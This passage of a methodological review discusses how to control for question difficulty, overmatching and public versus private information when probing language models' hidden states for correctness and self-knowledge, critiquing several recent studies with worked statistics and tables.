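|---|---|---|---|
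| Gap in average true solve rate | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Win rate, perfect reading of difficulty | 92% | 83% | 67% |
| Win rate, correlation of 0.64 | 76% | 66% | 54% |

So with eight attempts, a realistic difficulty probe would produce exactly the 66% that the researcher observed. Neither a balance check nor a significance test on the measured rates would reveal the problem, because those rates are equal. *A common misapplication of statistical inference* (Sassenhagen and Alday, 2016) criticises the use of significance tests to control for nuisance variables for other reasons.

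Thorndike (1942) described this effect in *Regression Fallacies in the Matched Groups Experiment*, and showed that matched groups from different populations will differ systematically on other measures, by an amount that depends on how far apart the populations are and how strongly the measures correlate. Unreliable measurement does less harm when the groups start out similar. Kahneman (1965) makes this point about analysis of covariance, which adjusts for a variable by regression. If the groups do not differ greatly on that variable, errors in measuring it make the adjustment less effective but do not bias it systematically.

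The most direct remedy is to run new attempts on the matched questions and compare the two averages. With 100 pairs and eight new attempts per question, the difference has a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.16 would be easy to detect. The researcher can also match on the shrunken estimates instead of the measured rates. In the example, this would pair a hedged question answered correctly in 6 of 8 attempts with an unhedged one answered correctly in 3 of 8, because their expected true rates are 0.56 and 0.54. This correction requires good estimates of each pool's mean and spread.

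Measurement error also affects studies that use a difficulty baseline. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs is Harder than You Think* (2019), a commentary on work by Jacob Westfall and Tal Yarkoni, explains that adding a variable measured with error to a regression only partly controls for what the variable represents. Even if a label depends only on true difficulty, hidden states can improve on a baseline that contains the measured solve rate, because they add a second noisy measure of difficulty.

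### Differences that matching creates

Matching on one variable can make the groups differ on another. Meehl (1970), in *Nuisance variables and the ex post facto design*, raised this objection to studies that compare groups the researcher did not assign at random. Psychologists now call the problem systematic unmatching.

Suppose the hedging data contain 200 questions of each of these four kinds.

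| Topic | Reasoning steps | True solve rate | Model hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | One | 0.9 | No |
| Familiar | Several | 0.6 | No |
| Obscure | One | 0.6 | Yes |
| Obscure | Several | 0.3 | Yes |

In the full data, half the hedged questions and half the unhedged ones require several steps, so the number of steps does not predict hedging. Only the questions with a solve rate of 0.6 have a partner of equal difficulty. In each of those pairs, the hedged question takes one step and the unhedged one takes several. Matching therefore makes the number of steps predict hedging perfectly, and a probe trained on these pairs could reach 100% accuracy by detecting the number of steps.

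Comparing the groups on features the researcher did not match on would expose this problem. Correcting it is harder, because no two questions in the table have the same solve rate and number of steps but different labels. *Balancing Multiple Goals In Observational Study Design* proposes a strategy that can help in less extreme cases. Investigators match once on all variables and once with some left out, because the two comparisons together give stronger evidence than either alone. In the example, a researcher could match once on solve rate and once on number of steps. A probe that detects only one of these features would fall to 50% on the pairs matched on that feature, but a probe that combines them could still pass both tests.

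Breaugh and Arnold (2007), in *Controlling Nuisance Variables by Using a Matched-Groups Design*, used simulations to study systematic unmatching and regression to the mean, and judged that researchers had paid too little attention to both. Matching on several sensible variables also doesn't guarantee that groups are alike in other ways. *Matching of chronic hospitalized patient groups* (Rappaport, Chinsky and Mace, 1972) reports two experiments, with 386 patients in total, in which groups matched on age, sex, length of hospital stay and demographic factors still had markedly different scores on behaviour scales and psychological tests.

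### Comparing two sets of questions

A related problem arises when a study compares two sets of questions that are equally hard on average. The classic case comes from research on schizophrenia. Patients tend to do worse than other people on almost every task, so researchers looked for tasks on which they did especially badly. *This Week's Citation Classic* (Chapman and Chapman, 1984) revisits the two psychologists' 1973 argument that many of these specific deficits were artefacts. A general deficit produces the largest gap on the tests with the greatest reliability and variance, which tend to have questions of medium difficulty.

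The item response formula shows how this can happen even when difficulty is the same. Suppose one group's ability is half a unit above the difficulty of every question and the other group's is half a unit below it. On a test with a discrimination of 1, the groups get 62% and 38% right, a gap of 24 points. On a test with a discrimination of 3, they get 82% and 18% right, a gap of 64 points. The difference in ability is the same on both tests, although the second seems to reveal a much larger deficit. Miller et al. (1995), in *Task-Difficulty and Cognitive Deficits in Schizophrenia*, similarly warn that changing a task's difficulty in an experiment may change the gap between patients and others simply by changing the variance of true scores.

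Label errors can create misleading evidence for claims such as "the model represents correctness more clearly in medicine than in history". Suppose a probe would win 80% of pairs in both subjects if every label were right, but 10% of the history pairs have their labels reversed. Its measured win rate in history is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%, compared with 80% in medicine. Matching the subjects on solve rate would not remove this difference.

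Chapman and Chapman recommended matching tests on reliability, the shape of the score distribution, and the mean, variance and shape of the item difficulty distribution. They also advised measuring these properties only in the healthy group. When comparing an original model with a modified one, the equivalent would be to measure difficulty only on the original, so that the modification can't affect the matching.

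### Differences that matching leaves in place

The items in a pair can be equally difficult and still differ in format or wording. A probe that tells them apart is not detecting only difficulty, but it may be detecting those differences rather than the target signal.

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) show how strong this effect can be. They probed Qwen3-14B for three kinds of reasoning: deductive, inductive (generalising from examples) and abductive (finding the best explanation). As is common in such studies, each kind came from a different benchmark, with 250 questions each. A linear probe on layer 32 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but it could have reached the same accuracy by recognising the benchmark.

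The abductive questions had two answer options and the others had four, so the number of options alone identifies every abductive question. (The study reports only 33.3% accuracy for a classifier with this input, but the best rule would reach 66.7%.) The probe still distinguished the two benchmarks with four options almost perfectly. The model's accuracy also ranged from 73.2% to 93.6% across the benchmarks, so difficulty was a confounder too. Matching on solve rate would have removed that confounder but left the differences in vocabulary, subject and layout.

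*PARALLAX* found a similar problem in benchmarks for hallucination detectors. Four of its six benchmarks put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. These pairs share a question, so difficulty is equal. Yet a simple measure of wording similarity, which doesn't use the model's hidden states, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The study's own probe, DRIFT, which reads changes between layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

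The drop of 0.34 is strong evidence that supplied answers make detection easier, but wording may not be the only cause, since a model's own errors can also be subtler. The text measure is also hard to interpret. The published formula compares the false answer with the reference answer, which gives one value for the pair and can't by itself rank one answer above the other, so the code presumably differs from the formula.

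### Overmatching

Matching the groups on something that is part of the target signal, or that the signal produces, is called overmatching and can hide a real effect.

Suppose the researcher believes that the hedging probe detects the model's own uncertainty, an internal estimate of how likely it is to answer correctly. If this estimate is perfect, it equals the true solve rate, so it is the same for both questions in a matched pair. The probe then falls to 50% on the matched pairs even though the hidden states contain the estimate. If the estimate is imperfect, it differs between questions of equal solve rate only because of its errors. The matched pairs would then test whether the model hedges when it misjudges its own ability, rather than whether the probe detects the model's uncertainty.

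The control should therefore depend on which rival explanation the researcher wants to rule out. To rule out that the probe detects questions that would look hard to anyone, the researcher can match questions on their difficulty for people or for other models. The model's own solve rate can still vary, so the probe can use private information about the model's ability. To show that a probe detects something about one particular attempt, the researcher can instead match on the model's own solve rate.

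Matching on consequences of the signal is just as risky. In Kirin's logic puzzles, correct answers usually reached their conclusion later than incorrect ones. If a probe fails after a researcher matches the answers on timing, it may have been detecting only timing. But if careful reasoning both takes longer and leads to correct answers, the probe could also fail because the matching removed most of the difference between careful and hasty attempts.

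The study by Sahoo and colleagues contains a clear case of overmatching by regression. They regressed source benchmark, number of options and response length out of the hidden states. The probe's accuracy then fell from 100% to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that format accounted for all of the separation.

In the study's data, however, the source benchmark is the label. Regressing it out subtracts the average hidden state of each kind of reasoning, which leaves all three kinds with nearly the same average. Logistic regression on balanced classes with equal averages gives every input a weight of zero, so the probe would have fallen to chance whatever the hidden states contained. The study acknowledges that this step may remove genuine signal and leaves a milder version, which would not regress out the source benchmark, to future work. Because benchmark and label overlap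 perfectly, neither the original 100% accuracy nor the fall to chance is evidence about whether the reasoning modes are separate.

### Success on unseen questions

A win rate on held-out pairs can still be too high if the researcher used those pairs to choose the layer. Suppose no layer contains any signal, and the researcher tests 40 layers on the same 100 pairs. If the layers' results were independent, the best layer's win rate would be about 61% on average. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation is smaller, but it can easily make a null result look like a success. Choosing the layer on the training questions avoids this.

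Unseen questions can also come from the same benchmark as the training questions, in which case they share its format, topics and method of labelling. *PARALLAX* trained the DRIFT probe on each benchmark in turn and tested it on the others. When trained on HaluBench, a mixed set of questions, DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.804 on HaluBench, 0.595 on TruthfulQA and 0.522 on RAGTruth, where the answers have to agree with supplied documents. The exact figures should be treated with caution, because the study's main results give 0.91 for DRIFT on HaluBench, but the pattern still suggests that much of what the probe learned was specific to one benchmark.

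Held-out questions from the same benchmark are enough to support the claim that difficulty doesn't explain a result. To claim that the probe detects a general signal of falsehood, a researcher must also test it on other benchmarks and match those on difficulty too. Otherwise, the probe could transfer only because hard questions have something in common across benchmarks.

### Reading a null result

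A win rate that does not differ significantly from 50% can mean that the effect is absent or that the study was too small to detect it. To distinguish these, the researcher should decide in advance on the smallest win rate that would matter, then compare the whole confidence interval with it.

Suppose that threshold is 55%, and the observed win rate is 51%.

| Independent pairs | 95% interval | Reading |
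|---|---|---|
| 250 | 45% to 57% | Unresolved: chance and a meaningful effect are both possible |
| 2,000 | 49% to 53% | Any effect is smaller than the threshold |

Only the larger study supports the claim that the probe has no useful advantage on these pairs, although both studies have the same win rate and neither result is significant.

Even a narrow interval around 50% applies only to the probe and training set used. A positive control can show whether the method could have found anything. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the same number of pairs to detect something that the hidden states almost certainly contain, such as the topic of the question. If this probe also fails, the training set was probably too small or the hidden states came from an unsuitable place in the model. If it succeeds, the null result is more informative, although detecting a weaker signal might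 still require more data. The researcher also has to rule out overmatching before concluding that the signal was absent.

### How large a hidden difference would have to be

No list of measured features is complete, so a critic can always suggest that the pairs differ in something nobody measured. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such a hidden difference would have to be to explain the result.

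For matched pairs, suppose the hidden difference makes the probe up to Γ times as likely to favour the positive example as the negative one. On its own, it could then produce a win rate of at most

Γ / (1 + Γ).

The researcher increases Γ from 1, which means no hidden difference, until the observed win rate is no longer significantly above the highest rate that a hidden difference of that size could produce by itself. In the hedging example, 165 wins in 250 pairs give a 95% interval of about 60% to 72%. The result therefore stops being significant when a hidden difference could produce a win rate of about 60%, which corresponds to a Γ of 1.5.

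We can also express this as a difference between the groups. If the probe read the hidden variable perfectly, the hedged and unhedged questions would have to differ on it by about 0.36 standard deviations. If the probe's score correlated with the variable at only 0.64 within each group, the groups would have to differ by about 0.56 standard deviations.

The researcher can then ask whether a difference of that size is plausible. For difficulty itself, the researcher can use the regression calculation. If the solve rates came from eight attempts, leftover difficulty could produce a win rate of 66%, which is more than enough. With 64 attempts it could produce only about 54%, so another confounder would have to contribute. For unmeasured features, the measured ones are a rough guide. If prompt length, topic and number of steps each separate the pairs by no more than 53%, an unmeasured feature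 would have to separate them considerably better than any of these does.

More similar pairs can make a result harder to explain away. Suppose the probe's score is on average one point higher for the hedged question. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 2, the win rate is about 69%, which corresponds to a Γ of 2.2. If pairing questions from the same topic reduces that standard deviation to 1, the win rate rises to 84% and the corresponding Γ to 5.3. (A real analysis would use the lower ends of the intervals.)

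*Matching for balance, pairing for heterogeneity in an observational study* (2014) uses this principle to compare for-profit and not-for-profit high schools in Chile. The method first selects the largest sample in which the groups are balanced, then pairs students within it so that the differences in outcome vary as little as possible. A probing study could likewise balance difficulty across the whole sample and then pair questions by topic and format. Researchers should choose the pairs without looking at the scores of the probe being tested.

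### Information that the model may not use

Even if all five premises hold, the result shows only that a probe can extract the information. The model may not use it to produce its answer. Researchers can test whether it does by shifting the hidden states along the probe's direction, as Lugoloobi and Russell did for difficulty. They also need to try shifts of the same size in random directions, because any large disturbance may change the output.

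Sahoo and colleagues ran such a test on up to 15 questions that Qwen3-14B had got wrong. They shifted its hidden states along the direction from the average for one kind of reasoning to the average for another. The model then answered 40.0% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. Without the random directions for comparison, the 40.0% might have looked like strong evidence that the model uses the direction they tested.

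Five of the random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives a p-value of (5 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.286. The study concludes from this that the direction has no functional role, but the experiment is too small to distinguish a direction that does nothing from one that has a substantial effect. Even if all 15 questions were used, 40% is only six correct answers, with a 95% interval from about 20% to 64%.

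## Separating self-knowledge from knowledge of the question

Some researchers claim that a language model represents, before it answers, whether its answer will be right. The evidence is usually a probe that predicts correctness from the hidden state at the end of the question. Pairs of answers to the same question can't test this claim, because the probe gives both answers the same score. Matching different questions on the model's own solve rate would be overmatching, because that rate is what the model is claimed to represent.

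One way to control for item difficulty is to compare the probe with a predictor that is given the same question but has no access to the model's hidden states. If this predictor does equally well, the probe's score is not evidence of self-knowledge.

### Public and private information

Public information is whatever another reader of the question could use to predict whether the model will be right. It includes the topic, the format, and how hard the question is for people or for models in general. Private information is specific to the model's internal state, such as whether it has retrieved the answer from what it learned in training.

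Suppose two models that usually fail on old film trivia are asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Model A happened to learn that it was Rod Steiger, and model B did not. Any reader can see that the question is old film trivia, so a predictor using only public information would predict that both models will fail. To predict A's success, a predictor has to detect something in A's hidden state.

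In the example, if A is good at film trivia in general, anyone who has seen its results on other film questions can predict its success on this one. That prediction is about A, but it uses only public information because it doesn't require A's hidden states. If B also knows that Steiger won, its hidden states may show that the answer is available, and a probe on them will then correctly predict that A succeeds, using B's private information as a substitute for A's.

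A model can also have private information without having self-knowledge in the everyday sense. A's hidden state may differ only because it already contains the name "Steiger", with no separate estimate of how reliable that name is.

### What the question alone reveals

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tried to measure how much of a probe's success comes from public information, which they call question-side information. They studied LLaMA-3-8B on factual questions and found several shortcuts in common datasets.

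One shortcut is the question's domain. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a probe can score well by recognising history questions. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions in 31 domains, LLaMA's success rate tended towards 0 or 1 depending on the domain. Another shortcut is question type, because guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right. On Mintaka, a general-knowledge dataset, the model answered 73% of yes/no questions correctly but only 40% of questions with a numerical answer.

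Incomplete answer keys have a similar effect. In ParaRel, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. Correct answers to questions about people's fields therefore tend to be marked wrong, and a probe can predict this by recognising the kind of question.

Nobody can list every shortcut, so Seo and colleagues estimate their combined effect with a measure called the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They convert each question into a vector with sBERT, a text-embedding model with only 22.7 million parameters. They then train a classifier on these vectors to predict whether LLaMA will answer correctly. The classifier never sees LLaMA's hidden states, and sBERT is too small to know many of the facts itself. The classifier's AUROC is the AQE, and the formula for the private contribution is

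private contribution ≈ AUROC of the probe on the model's hidden states − AQE.

They also made versions of the datasets with fewer shortcuts, either by removing certain types of question or by training and testing on different domains. The table gives AUROC in percent, with differences calculated before rounding. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and those in Explain require describing a person, place or work.

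| Dataset | Hidden-state probe | AQE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 88.8 | 82.6 | 6.2 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 70.3 | 57.6 | 12.8 |
| Mintaka, original | 77.1 | 66.7 | 10.4 |
| Mintaka, no yes/no or numerical questions | 75.7 | 64.1 | 11.6 |
| HotpotQA, original | 80.6 | 70.1 | 10.4 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 73.2 | 55.4 | 17.8 |
| Explain, original | 84.7 | 69.4 | 15.3 |
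| Explain, new domains | 68.6 | 61.9 | 6.7 |

(The published differences for the original Mintaka and HotpotQA are 8.5 and 12.2, but they seem to subtract figures that belong to another dataset.)

On the original ParaRel, the probe scored 88.8%, only 6.2 points above the 82.6% scored by a classifier with no access to the model. Removing shortcuts lowered the probe's score on every dataset, by 1 to 18 points.

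Seo and colleagues also tested a predictor that uses only the model's next-token probabilities after an instruction to answer in one word. On ParaRel's new domains it reached 73.1%, slightly better than the hidden-state probe. They argue that a single confidence score can hold little information about the question, so it should be mostly private. But a model may be less confident on hard questions in general, and then the score can hold a good deal of public information.

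### Why the two contributions do not add up

The subtraction assumes that the public and private contributions to AUROC add up, which they generally do not. Suppose that public and private information each provide a score, and that within each label the two scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. If a score has an AUROC of Φ(z), the best combination of the two satisfies

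z² = z_public² + z_private².

| Public information alone | Private information alone | Both | Difference between both and public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

The private information is the same in both rows, but the subtraction makes it look four times as large when the shortcuts are weak.

The difference grew on three of the four datasets after shortcuts were removed, and Seo and colleagues infer that the probes made more use of private information. Under the formula above, however, the private signal's own AUROC would have fallen from 0.78 to 0.69 on ParaRel and from 0.75 to 0.73 on HotpotQA. The formula assumes independent, normal signals, and the real ones may not be, but the growing differences are not good evidence that the private contribution grew.

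Like any difficulty baseline, the AQE also misses some public information, which remains after the subtraction and gets counted as private. For example, LLaMA probably encodes more accurate information than sBERT about how famous a person is, or how often the facts in a question appear in print.

### Recent facts and obscure facts

The date of a fact is a particularly strong public cue, because models usually fail on questions about events after the end of their training data (the cutoff). *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* includes obscure older questions, such as the one about Rod Steiger, to weaken this cue. Its benchmark has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered 62% of the 143 well-known older questions correctly, 33% of the 153 obscure older ones and 19% of the 488 recent ones.

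Adding the obscure questions does not remove the confounder by itself. A score that detects only whether a question is recent has an AUROC of 0.68 on the well-known and recent questions and 0.66 on all three groups. The stricter test uses only questions from before the cutoff, so detecting recency cannot help.

On those questions, a linear probe predicted correctness with 84.8% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for always guessing the more common label. A classifier using only the question's domain and whether the benchmark's creator considered it obscure reached 81.8%, so most of the probe's 32-point margin could reflect knowledge of the question rather than self-knowledge. Domain alone is informative, since the model got 77% of the older history questions right but only 27% of the cinema questions. On the obscure questions, a classifier using features such as length, digits and capital letters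 reached 83.0%, while the probe reached 80.5%. With only 153 questions, this comparison can't rule out a small contribution from self-knowledge.

The study found a much stronger signal for upcoming refusals. Among the questions that Qwen did not answer correctly, the probe distinguished refusals from wrong answers with 89.4% accuracy, 7.4 points better than the best text classifier. All the refusals concerned recent events, but the probe kept its advantage when the comparison used only recent questions, with a margin of 9.6 points. This information is specific to the model, but it is not necessarily about what the model knows. The probe's direction corresponded mainly to the word "As", which began most refusals, so the probe was probably detecting the opening words the model was about to produce.

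Results for correctness varied widely between models. The study compared each probe with the best text classifier on samples of PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

| Model | Gain on PopQA | Gain on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 points | 9.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 points | 21.3 points |

Size does not explain the gap, because Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Excluding refusals reduced Llama's gains, but only to 20.8 and 17.7 points. The study suggests that the gap comes from a training stage that taught Llama to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently but wrongly. The models differ in many other ways, so this remains a hypothesis.

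Part of Llama's large gains may also come from public information. For example, the hidden states of almost any language model might encode how well known an actor is, which counts of words and capital letters can't capture. Testing this requires a predictor that represents the question as well as the model under study does.

### Another language model as the observer

A second language model is an obvious choice for comparison. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to predict whether they or other models would answer questions correctly, fine-tuning the whole predictor instead of training a probe on its hidden states. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with about 10,000 for training and 3,500 for testing. The table shows the AUROC for two large models that predicted their own and each other's correctness.

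| Predictor | Model whose correctness it predicts | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When the predictors were shown the answer, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. This is probably because grading an answer takes subject knowledge, and Qwen has more of it, with an MMLU accuracy of 83.5% compared with 78.3% for Llama.

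Removing the answer takes away most of this advantage. Llama still predicted its own correctness no better than Qwen predicted Llama's. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no private information about their own correctness. They found the same pattern without fine-tuning, where Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of correctness for all five models tested. It predicted Gemma3-4B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.587 for Gemma3-4B's predictions of its own correctness.

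These comparisons mix self-knowledge with the general strength of the predictor. To separate them, we can average the advantage of self-prediction over both models. For the question-only results, this gives

½ × [(0.763 − 0.732) + (0.747 − 0.753)] ≈ 0.01.

Qwen's greater strength raises one difference and lowers the other, so it cancels in the average if the effect is the same size for both targets. The same calculation gives 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. All three averages are positive, but the published tables have no confidence intervals, and a single AUROC on 3,500 questions has a standard error of about 0.01. The data are therefore consistent with either no private information or a small amount.

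Xiao and colleagues also found that other models' results help predict whether a model will answer correctly. They trained one Qwen3-8B predictor on the results of eight models, including its own. Given both the question and the answer, it predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's results. The eight-model predictor had eight times as many training examples, which may explain some of the gain. It also predicted Phi-3-mini's correctness better than a predictor trained specially for that model (0.876 to 0.853), although its training data included none of that model's results. Much of what predicts correctness is evidently common to many models.

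### Questions on which two models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide private information, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They tested three target models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) on five datasets. Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA tested factual knowledge without supporting documents. MATH and GSM1K (about 1,000 school problems) tested mathematical reasoning.

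For each target model, the study trained several linear probes to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The self-probe used the target's hidden states at the last token of the question. The peer probes used another model's hidden states for the same question, but their labels recorded whether the target was right. The study also trained probes on embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text-embedding model far larger than sBERT. The main measure was the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best peer probe, averaged over layers.

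On the full test sets, the self-probes had no general advantage. Gemma's self-probe was slightly better than its peers on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best peer states for predicting the other models. Its advantage therefore seems to come from representing the questions better rather than from self-knowledge.

The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. If B's hidden states perfectly revealed whether B would be right, a peer probe could predict A's correctness on the factual questions with about 80% accuracy without detecting anything about A. A tie between the self-probe and the peer probe may therefore mean that neither model has private information, or that both do and B's is a good substitute for A's.

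Ashuach and colleagues therefore evaluated the probes on disagreement subsets, the questions that one model answered correctly and the other incorrectly. These subsets contained roughly 800 to 3,000 questions per model pair on the four larger datasets but only 142 to 216 on GSM1K.

Item response theory shows why this controls for difficulty. Let θ_A and θ_B be the models' abilities. In the one-parameter version, if the two results are independent once ability and difficulty are fixed, then

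P(A is right | exactly one model is right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B))).

The question's difficulty, b, cancels out. It affects whether exactly one model succeeds, but it does not help predict which one. However, b does not cancel completely if one model's success rate falls faster than the other's as questions get harder.

The researchers trained the probes on the full data and selected these subsets only for testing. Within a subset, A is right exactly when B is wrong, so a peer probe trained there could detect whether B will succeed and reverse the prediction. B's private information would then be as useful as A's.

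In the main analysis, the self-probe was significantly better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. Small neural networks used as probes gave the same pattern. The self-probe had no such advantage in mathematics. A repeat of the experiment included Qwen-3-32B as a fourth target and an additional peer, which made the best peer probe harder to beat. The table shows the self-probe's advantage in AUROC on the disagreement subsets, with asterisks for significant differences.

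| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034* | 0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032* | 0.018* | 0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015* | 0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | 0.022* | 0.015* | −0.009 |

Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%. This seems to mean that the self-probe closes about 5% of the gap between the peer probe's AUROC and a perfect score. The significant differences in the table are only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. The significance tests compare ten cross-validation folds, whose training sets largely overlap, so the p-values are probably somewhat too low.

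The scores also fell sharply. The self-probes had an AUROC of about 0.75 or slightly higher on the full factual datasets, but the published percentages imply that those of the three original models averaged only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreement subsets. Ashuach and colleagues expected a fall because models tend to be less certain on questions where they disagree, which makes their correctness harder to predict. Scores also fell because the probes could no longer use shared difficulty as a cue. Any remaining private information is too weak to predict individual answers reliably.

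### Whether the disagreement result shows private information

Distribution shift could explain the advantage, since the questions on which models disagree are unusual and self-probes may perform better on such questions. Ashuach and colleagues reply that a general shift should harm both kinds of probe about equally, but the peer probes were harmed more.

This reply is incomplete because the subsets penalise peer probes in another way. A peer probe trained on the full data may have learned that A tends to be right when B is right, but in the disagreement subset A is always wrong when B is right. Suppose A's hidden states contain no private information about A's correctness and its self-probe scores 0.50, while B's private information lowers the peer probe's score to 0.47. A's self-probe then scores 0.03 higher despite this lack of private information.

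Even in that case, B would have private information about itself, so the result would still be evidence that some models have such information. To attribute private information to a particular target, a researcher also has to check that the target's self-probe scores above 0.5. On TriviaQA, Llama's layer-averaged score was barely above chance. The evidence is stronger at the best layers, where the three original models' self-probes scored roughly 0.53 to 0.59 on the factual datasets.

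The pattern across layers is also evidence of a private factual signal. The self-probe had no advantage in the earliest layers, which mostly represent the wording of the question. Its advantage became reliable about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the model and then grew. One would expect this if the probe detects whether the model has retrieved a fact.

Another experiment reduced each question to its names and nouns. Probes on the target's hidden states for this text kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. Much of the factual signal therefore concerns the people and things in the question, though it could come from their public fame as well as the model's private familiarity with them.

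For mathematics, Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success depends on the structure of the problem, which is available to every model. The timing of the probe may be just as important, because the models had up to 2,048 tokens to solve a mathematics problem but only 32 to answer a factual question. At the end of a mathematics question, the model still has most of the work to do, so there may be little private information to detect. A probe placed later in the solution might detect some. The GSM1K results are especially uncertain because the subsets are small.

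The disagreement result is consistent with the main finding of Xiao and colleagues. Both studies found no general advantage for self-prediction on a full set of questions, where a good outside observer with a record of the model's past results predicts about as well as the model itself. They differ over whether a small private signal remains after removing what models have in common, which only Ashuach and colleagues tested directly.

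*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no private information in a related task, predicting how a model's behaviour would change under different conditions. After training on identical data about each model's behaviour, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The paper describes earlier results on privileged access as mixed. It did not separately test cases where the two models behave differently, so similar behaviour could have hidden a small advantage in self-prediction here too. Testing the fine-tuned predictors from either study only on cases where the models disagree would test whether the private factual signal is specific to probes.

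## Separating correctness from the model's belief in its answer

Once a model has written an answer, a probe can read the hidden states for that answer, and comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question again controls for difficulty. But this comparison does not control for the model's belief in its answer. Models believe their correct answers more often than their incorrect ones, so a probe that detects only belief will usually score the correct answer higher.

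Lu measured belief by asking each model, in a separate turn, whether the answer it had just given was correct. The table covers 912 same-question pairs from Qwen2.5-7B, which was asked to name the actor who played a given film role. The last column shows the credit a score would get if it depended only on this self-judgement.

| Verdict on the correct answer | Verdict on the incorrect answer | Pairs | Credit per pair |
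|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | Endorsed | 325 | ½ |
| Endorsed | Rejected | 444 | 1 |
| Rejected | Endorsed | 45 | 0 |
| Rejected | Rejected | 98 | ½ |

The credits add up to 655.5, a within-question win rate of 72%. The same calculation gives 55% to 75% across Lu's eight combinations of model and subject. A probe can therefore easily pass a same-question test using only the verdict.

### Lu's crossed design

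Lu tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,549 mathematics problems with numerical answers and 17,856 film questions. Each model answered every question eight times. When a model gave both correct and incorrect answers to a question, Lu kept one of each at random and asked the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu converted the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" into a score between 0 and 1, and kept a pair only if both scores were at least 0.7 or at most 0.3, which excludes uncertain judgments.

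Crossing correctness with self-judgement gives four cells.

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is incorrect | C | D |

In cells A and D, the model's verdict on its own answer is right, so a probe that tracks correctness and one that tracks self-judgement should rank the two cells the same way. In the conflict cases, B and C, the verdict is wrong, so the correctness probe should score B above C and the self-judgement probe should score C above B.

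The hidden states come from the last token of the answer, before the model sees the question about its belief. Let A, B, C and D also stand for the average hidden state in each cell. Lu defines three directions:

- mixed = A − D
- self-judgement = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)]
- correctness = ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]

The mixed direction is the sum of the other two. It resembles an ordinary correctness probe trained on examples where the model's verdict is right.

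### What each direction predicts

Suppose correctness shifts the average hidden state by a vector c in one direction or the other, self-judgement shifts it by j, and their interaction shifts it by i. Measured from the overall average, the four cells are

A = c + j + i, B = c − j − i, C = −c + j − i, and D = −c − j + i.

Substituting these into the definitions cancels the interaction. The self-judgement direction becomes 2j, the correctness direction 2c and the mixed direction 2c + 2j. The difference between the two conflict cells is C − B = 2j − 2c, so the mixed direction scores C above B by

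(2c + 2j) · (2j − 2c) = 4(|j|² − |c|²).

This is positive if self-judgement affects the hidden states more than correctness does. The ranking of the conflict cases therefore shows which of the two influences an ordinary probe more.

The correctness direction should score B above C, and the same algebra gives a gap of 4(|c|² − c · j). If the two effects are at right angles, c · j is zero and the direction ranks the conflict cases correctly. If they overlap enough and self-judgement has the larger effect, the gap is negative and the direction ranks the cases backwards.

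### Results on the conflict cases

Lu fitted the directions on one subject and tested them on the conflict cases of the other, averaging over layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth. Each AUROC below measures how well a direction ranks cases by the property it is named after.

| Model | Self-judgement, maths to films | Correctness, maths to films | Self-judgement, films to maths | Correctness, films to maths |
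|---|---|---|---|---|
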